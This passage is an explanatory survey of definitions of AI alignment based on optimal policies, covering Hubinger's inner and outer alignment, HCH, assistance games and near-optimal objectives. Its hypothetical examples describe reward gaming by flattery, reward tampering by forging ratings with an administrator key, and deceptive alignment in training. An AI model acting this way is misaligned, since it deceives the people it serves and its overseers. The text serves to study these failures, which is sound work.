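# Should alignment be defined by the optimal policy for an objective?

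## Policies, objectives and the definitions at issue

Alignment, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Researchers need a way to tell which systems are aligned and which objectives are safe to train on. One way to define alignment is to judge an objective, or the system that pursues it, by the best possible behaviour for that objective. The best-known definitions of this kind are in Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), a post he wrote while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Other researchers prefer to consider the behaviour that real systems can reach, what a given system actually does, or its motives.

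Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more.

### Policies and optimal policies

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to run its helpdesk. At each step the agent sees a customer's message and then writes a reply, looks up an account or runs a command. When the conversation ends, the customer gives a rating out of ten.

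A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation the agent can observe. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The rule covers even situations that never come up, but it does not specify how a machine would compute it or how anyone would find it, so a lookup table too big for any computer is still a policy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) let the policy depend on the whole history of actions and observations. That suits a helpdesk agent, which reads what the customer types but cannot see the customer's machine.

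An objective is a function that scores behaviour, either a reward to maximise or a loss (a measure of error) to minimise. In reinforcement learning the score is usually the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives γ two jobs. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends. And early rewards weigh more than late ones: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps counts for 0.86, and one that arrives in 17 steps for 0.84. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. If the helpdesk caps its conversations at a fixed number of steps, γ can simply be 1, and the return is the customer's rating.

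To say what return a policy can expect, one needs a model of the world it acts in. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build from five components:

(S, A, P, γ, r)

S is the set of states the world can be in and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The discount factor γ is the one above, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action; earlier history makes no further difference. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is then its expected discounted return,

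V(π, s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

where E averages over all the chance in the world and in the policy itself. An optimal policy π⋆ is one whose value no other policy exceeds:

V(π⋆, s) = max over π of V(π, s), for every state s.

A finite MDP of this kind always has at least one policy that is best from every starting state, as Chi and colleagues note. Such a policy need not involve any randomness, and there may be several. A policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if its value is within ε of the best from every state, and its regret is how far its value falls short of the best.

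In the textbook definition, "max over π" ranges over every mapping from states to actions, whether or not any learner could find it.

### Whose objective?

So far "the objective" has meant the score that the company chose. The word becomes ambiguous once we discuss a trained system, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish three meanings of it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

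The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to select one model over another. For the helpdesk agent, it is the customer rating.

Only some trained models have a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. If training produces such a model, they call it a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, below instead of above) and its internal criterion the mesa-objective. This criterion is whatever training happened to find that gave good scores, not something programmers wrote. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser, because the search that led to it took place in its designer's head.

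A system's behavioural objective is the one it appears from the outside to be pursuing. Formally, it is the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover, where inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an objective from the behaviour that serves it. The term comes from Leike and colleagues, who used it for the reward function an agent seems to be optimising. They called the difference between that function and the reward model that trained the agent the "reward-result gap". How definitely an objective can be inferred from behaviour is disputed. In a trivial sense, everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap's could be "1 for behaving like this bottle cap, 0 otherwise".

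A system can have a meaningful behavioural objective without having a mesa-objective. In a February 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents plainly play to win, but he guessed that they contain a large collection of heuristics and little or no search towards an internally represented goal. He stressed that this was a guess, since nobody had looked inside them to check.

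The base objective can differ from the other two without anyone noticing during training. In an example from the 2019 paper, an agent learns to get through mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. A reward of 1 for reaching something red would have given identical scores on every training maze. In new mazes with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may go to the doors, or it may competently find its way to the red objects.

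### Hubinger's definitions

The 2019 paper also introduced two terms that spread quickly. It described outer alignment as the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want, and inner alignment as the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Neither description mentions the optimal policy. Hubinger introduced it in a November 2020 post, which he wrote because people had begun to use the terms in conflicting ways.

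| Term | Said of | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | an agent | It takes no action that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. |
| Intent alignment | an agent | The optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with people. |
| Outer alignment | an objective | Every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. |
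| Objective robustness | an agent | The optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with the base objective. |
| Capability robustness | an agent | It performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike those of training. |
| Inner alignment | a mesa-optimiser | The optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective. |

Four of the six conditions mention an optimum. The post does not separately define "impact aligned with the base objective", but the natural reading is that the policy does nothing bad by the base objective's standard. The researcher Paul Christiano had earlier used "intent alignment" in a quite different sense, for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants.

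Hubinger chose these conditions so that they would fit together in a diagram of implications:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

The first arrow applies to mesa-optimisers. If a model searches for whatever scores well on its mesa-objective, its behaviour should reveal that same objective, so if the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioural objective will be too. For the second arrow, outer alignment means that the base objective captures what people care about, and objective robustness means that the system's behavioural objective is aligned with the base objective. Together, they align the behavioural objective with what people care about. The third arrow adds competence. An agent that has a good behavioural objective and pursues it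 effectively in unfamiliar conditions should not do terrible things.

Each arrow runs one way, so solving the problems on the left is enough to solve the one on the right, but there may be other ways to solve it. For instance, a model that does no internal search can be objective robust, though inner alignment doesn't apply to it. Outer and inner alignment together are enough only for intent alignment, so the diagram doesn't divide all of alignment between them. An agent could have both and still cause a disaster by mistake.

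Hubinger illustrates the two kinds of robustness with another maze. Training uses small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and the reward is for reaching the exit. Deployment uses larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. An agent that gets lost in the larger mazes lacks capability robustness. An agent that navigates them expertly but stops at the arrow has capability robustness but lacks objective robustness. As he pointed out on AXRP, an agent that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow behave identically throughout training.

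Hubinger explains in a footnote why he refers to optimal policies even though the agents under discussion are not optimal. The optimal policy for a behavioural objective represents how the agent would behave if it never made any "mistakes". He means this mainly in the intuitive sense, but offers a more rigorous version as an option: take the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from infinite data, and look at the optimal policy for it. This idealisation excludes incompetence, so any remaining harm must come from the objective. Competence then becomes a separate requirement, capability robustness. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a July 2021 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, observes that capability robustness is exactly what must be combined with intent alignment in this sense to give impact alignment. If Hubinger had written "mesa-objective" instead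 of "behavioural objective", some other kind of robustness would be needed.

In an early version of the definition, an agent was intent aligned if its behavioural objective was "aligned with humans". A reader asked what it could mean for an objective to be aligned. Did it have to lead to good behaviour only when the agent pursued it moderately well, with the opportunities it would really have, or however powerfully the agent pursued it and whatever its opportunities? Hubinger first pointed to his definition of outer alignment, which made the two definitions circular, and then settled on the optimal policy. This is in effect the second reading, and it fits an argument he also made in 2020 for judging objectives at their optimum.

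In another footnote, Hubinger defines "perfect training and infinite data" to mean that the model achieves the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. He concedes that this gets tricky for reinforcement learning, where he instead requires the model to follow the optimal policy for the MDP it actually experiences.

### Four ways to run a helpdesk

The company with the helpdesk wants its customers' problems solved, but it trains the agent on ratings because those are what it can collect. The rating is thus a proxy objective, an objective written down in place of what people want. Suppose the ratings are stored on a server, and anyone who enters the administrator key, a particular string of 128 zeros and ones, can write whatever ratings they like. The agent can send commands to the server, but nothing it can read contains the key.

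Here are four policies, with the average rating each earns and its true value, meaning how good or bad people would judge its results if they saw everything.

| Policy | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 8.0 | 8 |
| Flatter the customer | 7.8 | 1 |
| Refuse hard cases | 5 | 5 |
| Enter the key and write its own ratings | 10 | −100 |

Flattery and entering the key both earn more reward than they should. Leike and colleagues would class flattery as reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a reward function that assigns high reward to something undesirable. Entering the key is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward model could in principle end gaming, but tampering may require more secure software and hardware. Their example of tampering is the game *Super Mario World*, which lets a player execute arbitrary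 code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score.

If the maximum is taken over every policy, the last of the four is optimal. The key is a string, and for every string there is a policy that sends it to the server as its first action, so one of those policies sends the key. That policy earns a 10, the top of the scale, so no other policy can outscore it. It is optimal even though no agent knows the key, because the definition of an optimal policy requires only that the mapping exist. Its true value is by far the lowest of the four.

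Now consider an agent that doesn't have the key. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys, so a random guess has about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of being right. Suppose the agent makes one guess at the start of a conversation and then solves the problem as usual. A correct guess would raise the rating from 8 to 10, so guessing adds an average of 2 × 3 × 10⁻³⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, of a point. If the delay annoys customers enough to lower the average rating by more than that, the agent does better not to guess. Training won't find the key by chance either. Even a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have only about a one in a billion chance of finding it. The best policy such an agent can find is to solve the problem, which has a rating of 8.0 and a true value of 8, the highest in the table.

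The objective is the same in both answers. Maximizing the company's ratings selects the worst policy in the table or the best one, depending on which set of policies we maximize over.

Hubinger's definitions appear to require the larger set. The MDP that the agent experiences includes a server that accepts one particular string of digits, and the optimal policy for that MDP sends it. Customer ratings are therefore not outer aligned. Whether the agent itself is aligned is less clear. If it has settled on solving problems and keeps doing so, it takes no action that anybody would object to, which makes it impact aligned. Whether it is intent aligned depends on its behavioural objective. An observer who takes into account that the agent has no key could equally well describe it as working to get problems solved or as working to raise its ratings. It is intent aligned on the first description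 but not on the second, because the optimal policy for ratings sends a string that the agent will never send.

The ratings still have a weakness even when only policies the agent can find are considered. Flattery scores only 0.2 less than solving the problem but is worth 1 instead of 8, so training that stopped slightly short of the best attainable policy could easily produce an agent that flatters.

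A definition of alignment could refer to the best policy among all that exist or among those a real training process could produce, perhaps including every policy within some ε of the best. It could also refer only to the policy the company deploys. Or it may be that no set of policies is enough, and the definition has to refer to whatever inside the agent causes its behavior.

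## The case for judging an objective by its optimal policy

An objective can be harmless in a weak agent and dangerous in a strong one. The reader who asked Hubinger what it means for an objective to be aligned gave the example of a robot that tries to beat someone at chess. A weak robot can only win by making good moves, but a stronger one with the same objective might figure out how to drug its opponent's tea.

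If we call the objective aligned in the first robot and misaligned in the second, we have to check it again every time somebody builds a better robot. If we judge the objective by its optimal policies instead, we only have to check it once. Suppose no optimal policy for the objective drugs the tea. Then any plan that involves drugging someone scores worse than some plan that doesn't, and a robot clever enough to find the best plan has no reason to drug anyone. The reader thought people often have this standard in mind, especially when they anticipate an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

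### Aligned at optimum

Hubinger had proposed a definition of this kind earlier in 2020. He thought the 2019 paper had left unclear what would count as closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' goal. One answer is that the loss must equal the goal, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, but he considered that nearly impossible to achieve. Another is that a loss function is aligned if training on it with a particular scheme produces aligned models. That makes sense, but it describes the loss and the scheme together.

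His own answer needs only the loss. Let 𝓜 be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, and let L(M) be the loss of a model M. The lowest achievable loss is

ℓ⋆ = min over M in 𝓜 of L(M)

and L is outer aligned at optimum if every M in 𝓜 with L(M) = ℓ⋆ is trying to do what we want.

Hubinger conceded that the set of all functions is "obviously too large", but he liked having a fully general definition. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) put the test less formally, asking whether we would like a model that was actually trying to optimise the given loss. The word "trying" leaves room for honest mistakes. When a reader asked why an optimal model would need that room, he replied that the optimum he most wanted to defend, a large organisation of humans, would still make some mistakes. Customer ratings fail this test too, because of the policy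 that enters the administrator key.

One reason to want a property of the loss function alone is that loss functions stay in use longer than architectures and training methods. Machine learning has become steadily better at training models to classify images, for example, but researchers soon dropped plain convolutional networks for networks with residual connections, even for that same task. A good loss function is therefore more likely to still be in use when someone builds a much more capable system. Hubinger agreed that what matters in the end is whether the trained model is safe, which also depends on the architecture and the biases of the training process, and allowed that progress could make work on loss functions obsolete too.

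### The argument from Goodhart's law

Hubinger thinks it matters what a model with perfect loss would do, even though no practical training run reaches perfect loss. His reason is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people or machines optimise it hard. He relied on a 2017 division of the law into four kinds by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

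| Kind | How the measure fails | At the helpdesk | Can it still happen on the way to an aligned optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal, such as luck | The top-rated agent happened to get cheerful customers | Yes |
| Extremal | The score follows the goal over the usual range but not at the far end | Ratings around 8 come from good service; a perfect 10 every time comes from the key | Hardly |
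| Causal | The score and the goal go together, but raising the score does nothing for the goal | Satisfied customers give tens, so the agent begs for tens | Hardly |
| Adversarial | An agent with another aim takes advantage of the measure | A model with a different objective behaves well so that training will leave it alone | Yes |

Suppose the company checks its ratings and finds that the best agent it can train solves problems. It then buys more computing power and trains harder. The new agent tries things that no earlier agent tried, and all of the company's evidence that ratings track good service comes from the earlier agents. The correlation may still hold, but the company has no particular reason to expect that, and in this example it knows that an agent that forges its ratings would score highest.

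Now suppose the company has a loss function that is aligned at optimum, so it knows in advance that every model with the best score is aligned. Extremal failure happens when the relation between score and goal breaks down at the extreme, but with this loss function the relation holds. Causal failure requires a way to reach the best score without achieving the goal, and no such way exists. Hubinger therefore claimed that alignment at optimum "almost entirely" rules out these two kinds of failure.

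He claimed less about the other two, which will not be present in the limit but can appear before it. A regressional failure could take the form of proxy alignment, in which a model learns an objective that was only correlated with the base objective in training, like the maze agent that heads for red things instead of doors. An adversarial failure could take the form of deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other objective detects that it is in training and performs well so that training won't change that objective.

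The argument doesn't prove that any real model is safe, and Hubinger didn't say that it does. Even for extremal failure, the guarantee covers only models that achieve the minimum loss, and the definition allows a model just above the minimum to be terrible. But more powerful training on a loss with an aligned optimum leads, if it goes far enough, to an agent that is trying to help, whereas training on customer ratings leads to one that cheats.

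### An optimum that we can describe

We can only use this test if we know what the optimal policy looks like, and often we don't. One proposal in Hubinger's overview is to train agents in a complex environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and following instructions. The agents that do best there might really accept human correction, or they might equally follow instructions because they have worked out that doing so gets them more resources. Hubinger found it hard to say which kind of agent would do best in the limit.

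His favoured example of a loss with a known optimum is imitative amplification, a version of a scheme by Paul Christiano. In this procedure, called Amp(M), a person answers questions with help from a model M. If the question is hard, such as why an entire office has lost its email, the person might ask M smaller ones: whether a certificate expired, what last night's update changed, and whether other offices have the same trouble. The person then combines the replies into an answer. M is trained to give the answer that Amp(M) would give, and its loss is the difference between M's answer and Amp(M)'s.

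Once M has improved, the person gets the improved model as an assistant, and the process repeats. Write M₀ for the first model, M₁ for a perfect imitation of a person who consults M₀, M₂ for a perfect imitation of a person who consults M₁, and so on. If each person asks three questions, an answer from M₅ is the answer that a tree of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people would give, with M₀ assisting the people at the bottom. The process settles when amplification makes no further difference:

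M = Amp(M)

Christiano calls this fixed point HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Reaching it exactly would require perfect prediction on every possible input, which Hubinger notes would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Nobody can build HCH, but people can reason about it because they know what it is made of and can choose which humans are in it and what instructions they follow. Hubinger hopes that all the optimisation in the tree would then come from those humans following their instructions.

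Approval-based amplification trains M to give the answer that a person, with M's help, would approve of most. Hubinger argued that, because every round of training maximises approval, its optimum is a tree with approval-maximising models between the people throughout, each shaping what the people near it see. This differs from "the answer HCH would most approve of". He thought it extremely likely that human approval can be gamed, in which case the tree isn't safe. Flattery is already used to game customer ratings, which are a simple form of approval.

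An obvious fix is to have people write their own answers first and then rate how close the model came. Hubinger doubted this would work, since the raters still see the model's answer, which could change how they rate it. He similarly objected that nobody knows what optimal play looks like in debate, where two models argue before a human judge.

Knowing what the optimal policy consists of doesn't settle whether it is aligned. Hubinger thought there was a strong case that a group of humans would be aligned if they were told not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs. One reader replied that human society is also a group of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. Another worried that many problems can't be broken into parts without a search for whatever answer gets the most approval, which would recreate the original problem inside the HCH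 tree. Hubinger usually replied that careful instructions might make HCH less capable, but that this was a different problem from misalignment. A reader pointed out that if capability doesn't count, HCH can be trivially aligned by telling everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted this and restated his claim, saying that an HCH made from real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be unaligned.

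He was also fairly optimistic that imitative amplification would be competitive. Imitating people's answers in text is a language modelling problem, so the method should benefit from general progress in language models. He had chosen to study loss functions separately because of this kind of durability.

### Is a person a safe thing to imitate?

Cohen and Hutter argue more directly for the safety of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner is supposed to be good at imitation. In their terms, the training process is aiming at a target that is already safe, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should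 be able to defend each step leading to it.

They go on to dispute six such stories, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over for its own purposes. In one, from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the system may need a component that chooses what to think about in order to predict people well. That component's goal is accurate prediction, and it might conclude that the best way to achieve this is to take over the world and use all its resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else. It may know a lot about the Earth, because it has to predict people who live there, but still have no reason to think its choices could change anything there.

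This reply concerns real learners and is plausible but not conclusive. The argument about the target seems stronger, but it establishes less than Hubinger needs. A perfect imitation of a human swindler would pass the extinction test and still cheat customers. History also provides evidence about individuals and the societies they have formed, whereas HCH could be a tree of far more people than have ever lived.

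Yudkowsky himself saw some merit in the idea. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* gives his account of the insight behind imitative amplification: "Trustworthy imitation of human external behavior would avert many default dooms". The post's author finds this somewhat compelling, but less than before, because he now thinks the line between imitation learning and reinforcement learning is blurry. Yudkowsky doubted that we could get trustworthy imitations at all. He expected real ones to be imperfect, and dangerous when people used them for vast amounts of work.

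### Separating two kinds of failure

Imitating a person amounts to predicting what the person would do and then doing it. So if training on prediction has a bad optimum, imitation has one too. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* uses this point to argue against the overview, which approved of imitative amplification but judged that STEM AI, a system trained only on scientific and technical problems, was probably not outer aligned.

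The worry in the overview concerned the universal prior, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that might have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of those programs could contain intelligent beings, who might predict the data correctly until their predictions were trusted, and then make false predictions that gave them influence over our world.

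The post answers by taking the word "optimal" literally. Hubinger requires the best possible loss on every data point, including data that the model meets after training. A predictor that tells the truth for years and then lies once has done worse than one that never lies, so it isn't optimal. If a science question has one correct answer, a model that always answers correctly must give that answer. The danger remains that training could find the wrong predictor without anyone noticing, but that is a problem of inner alignment. Hubinger likewise never counts deception as a failure of outer alignment.

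Judging an objective by its optimal policy lets researchers divide the work. One group can look for a metric on which optimal performance would be safe, while another looks for a training process that performs well enough on that metric, even if it never reaches the optimum. Without this idealisation, almost any failure could be blamed on either the objective or the training, and it would be hard to know which to fix.

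One point in the test's favour is that some prediction tasks fail it. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* makes an exception for forecasts that people act on. A system making such forecasts might get its lowest loss by choosing whichever forecast leads people to make the world more predictable. A world in which everyone is dead would be quite predictable, so the objective itself would reward a forecast that led to one, even if training had no flaws.

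### Unlimited computing power

MIRI applied a similar idealisation to AI research as a whole before Hubinger wrote his definitions. It asked how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. If nobody knows, the obstacle is that people don't yet understand what they want the computer to do, rather than a shortage of hardware or clever shortcuts.

Chess shows why such an understanding is useful. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards. He estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines, too many for any machine to follow. Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, but throughout those 47 years programmers knew what their programs were approximating and could tell a good shortcut from a bad one.

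Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, argued in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that alignment had not reached the stage chess reached in 1950. Even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody could write a program to pursue the simple goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program would have to recognise diamond even if its model of physics turned out to be wrong, and to reason about a world that contained the computer it was running on. Diamond is also an easier goal to specify than making people's lives go well.

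If we can't solve a problem even with unlimited computation, we don't understand it. A solution that needs unlimited computation may still have no practical use, but defenders of optimal-policy definitions need only the first claim. If an objective's optimal policy is bad, or nobody can describe it, the objective has a fault that faster computers won't remove.

### Assistance games

So far the optimum has been a way to test an objective that somebody already has. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to define the alignment problem itself. In their model, now usually known as an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

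R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

which depends on the state s, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ and the robot doesn't. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected discounted reward.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It watches the person make two items, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

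Say θ is 0.49, so that the person slightly prefers staples. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. Making one of each is worth only 1, but a robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. In the optimal pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

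The person's teaching and the robot's learning from it both follow from the definition of the best joint policy, without being programmed separately. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss both behaviours because it assumes that the person acts as if alone. The example also shows why a definition might refer to an optimum even if no robot will attain it. The optimum defines good assistance, so we can judge real robots by how close they come to it. But this standard depends on the robot's initial beliefs about θ and on how the model assumes people behave.

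### Incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses optimal policies to define when an objective gives an agent a reason to do something. It represents the agent's situation as a causal diagram, with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences. A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable, with all background conditions held fixed, would sometimes change the agent's decision. The variable has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to it.

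In one of their examples, a system predicts students' grades more accurately by using the high school each student attended. If race influences which school a student attends, then every optimal predictor may respond to race, even if race is never an input. They prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute such as race exists exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, meaning that some people would have received a different decision if their attribute had been different. Designers can often find possible incentives from the diagram alone, before they choose an architecture or train anything.

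Hubinger wanted the same advantage from a property of the loss function, but his standard is stricter. An objective is outer aligned at optimum only if every optimal model is aligned, whereas there is no response incentive if even one optimal policy ignores the variable. Removing the incentive therefore makes it possible for a policy to be both fair and optimal, but training could still produce an optimal policy that is unfair.

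## Definitions that refer to attainable or near-optimal policies

Suppose the helpdesk company moves its ratings to a computer that the agent cannot reach. No policy can then forge ratings, so solving the problem becomes the best remaining policy, and customer ratings pass Hubinger's test. But solving the problem still scores only 0.2 higher than flattery, so training could produce a flatterer.

Abram Demski objected to Hubinger's wording on these grounds in 2021. He liked the link between alignment and high performance, but thought good behaviour by the optimal policy was necessary but not sufficient. We don't expect training to find that policy, so an objective isn't good enough if some policies that score almost as well are severely misaligned.

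The original helpdesk example, where the key works, casts doubt even on whether passing the test is necessary. Its ratings fail because of a policy that no training run will find. So there is a case for including policies slightly below the best in the test and excluding those that nobody can reach.

### Every policy within ε of the best

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, give a definition that can do both. It starts from a verifier, a function Rₐ that takes a whole history of the world and returns 1 if the history is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. A policy π, together with the way the world works, gives every history h a probability P(h | π). Let Π be the class of policies that the learner chooses from. A reward function is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if

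One definition of alignment requires P(Rₐ(h) = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − δ for every policy π in Π whose value is within ε of the best in Π.

So every policy that comes within ε of the top score must produce an acceptable history with probability at least 1 − δ.

If ε is 0, only the policies with the top score count, and if δ is 0 as well, none of them may ever produce an unacceptable history. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues believe earlier writers on alignment had been describing this special case in words. It is close to Hubinger's "aligned at optimum", except that the verifier checks only what happened, not what the model was trying to do.

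They illustrate this kind of failure with self-driving cars. The reward penalises accidents, driving below the speed limit and jerky movement. One day all the cars stop, the passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the speed limit. This avoids accidents and almost all jerky movement, but the reward did not include people being able to use the cars.

To apply the definition to the helpdesk, treat each conversation as one history. Let the verifier accept conversations in which the agent solves the problem or refuses a hard case, and reject those in which it flatters the customer or forges a rating. Set δ at 0.05. The four policies in the table then give these verdicts on customer ratings:

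| Π | ε | Policies within ε of the best | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 0 | Enter the key | Fails |
| Attainable policies | 0 | Solve the problem | Passes |
| Attainable policies | 0.5 | Solve the problem, flatter the customer | Fails |

With ε at 0.5, any policy that scores at least 7.5 is in the set, and flattery scores 7.8.

It looks as though the ratings should pass for any ε below 0.2. They don't, because a policy can also mix. An agent that tosses a coin and flatters half its customers averages 7.9, so it is in the set at ε = 0.1. In general, if a bad policy scores c less than the best, an agent that follows it with probability p loses only pc, and it stays within ε of the best as long as p is no more than ε/c. The objective can then be aligned only if

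δ ≥ ε/c

For flattery, c is 0.2, so if δ is 0.05, the ratings pass only if ε is at most 0.01. If δ must be 0, the objective fails for every ε above 0, provided that the class allows mixing and contains a policy that reliably ends badly. Near-optimality alone never excludes a rare disaster, because a rare disaster barely lowers an average.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out a trivial repair that subtracts a large constant from the reward whenever the verifier would return 0. Subtracting 10 points for flattery raises c to 10.2. An agent within 0.5 of the best can then flatter at most 4.9% of its customers, so the ratings now pass at ε = 0.5. The repair is hard to apply because people have only an intuitive idea of the verifier and can't write it as a program. The company has the problem because it can't detect flattery automatically.

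They state this definition but then reject it. In their example, a fleet of robotic cars is safe, useful and comfortable, as designed, but professional drivers lose their jobs and social unrest follows. If the chance of unrest is greater than δ, the definition counts the reward function as misaligned, even though a technology without AI could have the same effect. Methane from cows and carbon dioxide from combustion engines would count as alignment failures too. They prefer to reserve the term for "strategic" cases, in which the learner changes the world while optimising its reward. Under their replacement definition, alignment depends on the one policy that training produces, evaluated in a simulator where people can check a sample of its behaviour.

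The complaint is fair, but it applies just as much when ε = δ = 0. It arises because the verifier scores whole histories without accounting for what the agent contributed to them. If riots break out for reasons unrelated to the cars, the history still gets a 0. A natural remedy is to check whether things went worse than they would have under some ordinary policy, and two of the definitions below do something like this.

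### The best program for a given machine

The class Π must still be specified. Russell and Subramanian proposed a way to do this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), long before the debate about alignment at optimum. They were studying what it means to act rationally, not misaligned objectives, but they also had to choose a set to maximise over.

Their perfectly rational agent follows a policy that is optimal among all policies. Because working out an action takes time, no real program can follow that policy in any environment of interest. In their example, chess under tournament rules, an exhaustive search like Shannon's would pick the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time.

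They therefore maximise over programs. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs that it can run, and V(l, M, E) the value that program l achieves on machine M in a set of environments E, averaged over their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is

l⋆ = the l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E)

A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected score in tournament chess. That program can exist, unlike the perfectly rational player, because by definition it runs on the machine.

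We could call an objective aligned for M if every bounded-optimal program for M is aligned. This definition doesn't rule out the policy that uses the administrator key. The key takes up 16 bytes, so a program with the right key written into it fits easily on any computer that could run a helpdesk. Limiting the machine rules out policies that need more memory or time than it has, but this policy needs little of either and is only hard to find.

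Averaging over environments does remove it. If E contains a server for every possible key, all equally likely, then a program with one key written into it gains almost nothing, and the best program solves problems. But the same averaging would also stop a perfectly rational agent from using the key, because that agent wouldn't know the key either.

The machine's limits matter if the server displays a scrambled version of the key. Anyone can compute the scrambled version from the key, but the fastest known way to recover the key is to try keys one after another. A function that maps every scrambled version to its key still exists, so the perfectly rational agent reads the screen and forges its ratings. As far as anybody knows, no program on the company's machine could recover the key before the conversation ends, so the bounded-optimal program keeps solving problems.

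This definition makes the optimum harder to describe. Shannon could describe perfect chess in 1950, but Russell and Subramanian joked that they were "not yet ready to announce" the best program for the 8-megabyte computer. They did find the best program for a much simpler task, in which a mail-sorting machine has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives at an unpredictable time. The machine uses neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Russell and Subramanian proved which sequence of networks is best, and in simulation it did about 7% better than the best single network, at around six letters a minute. In general, they agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, which would make it hard to use as a test. Hubinger preferred objectives whose optimum people can reason about, and nobody can reason about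 the best 8 megabytes of code in the same way.

### The best of what people already do

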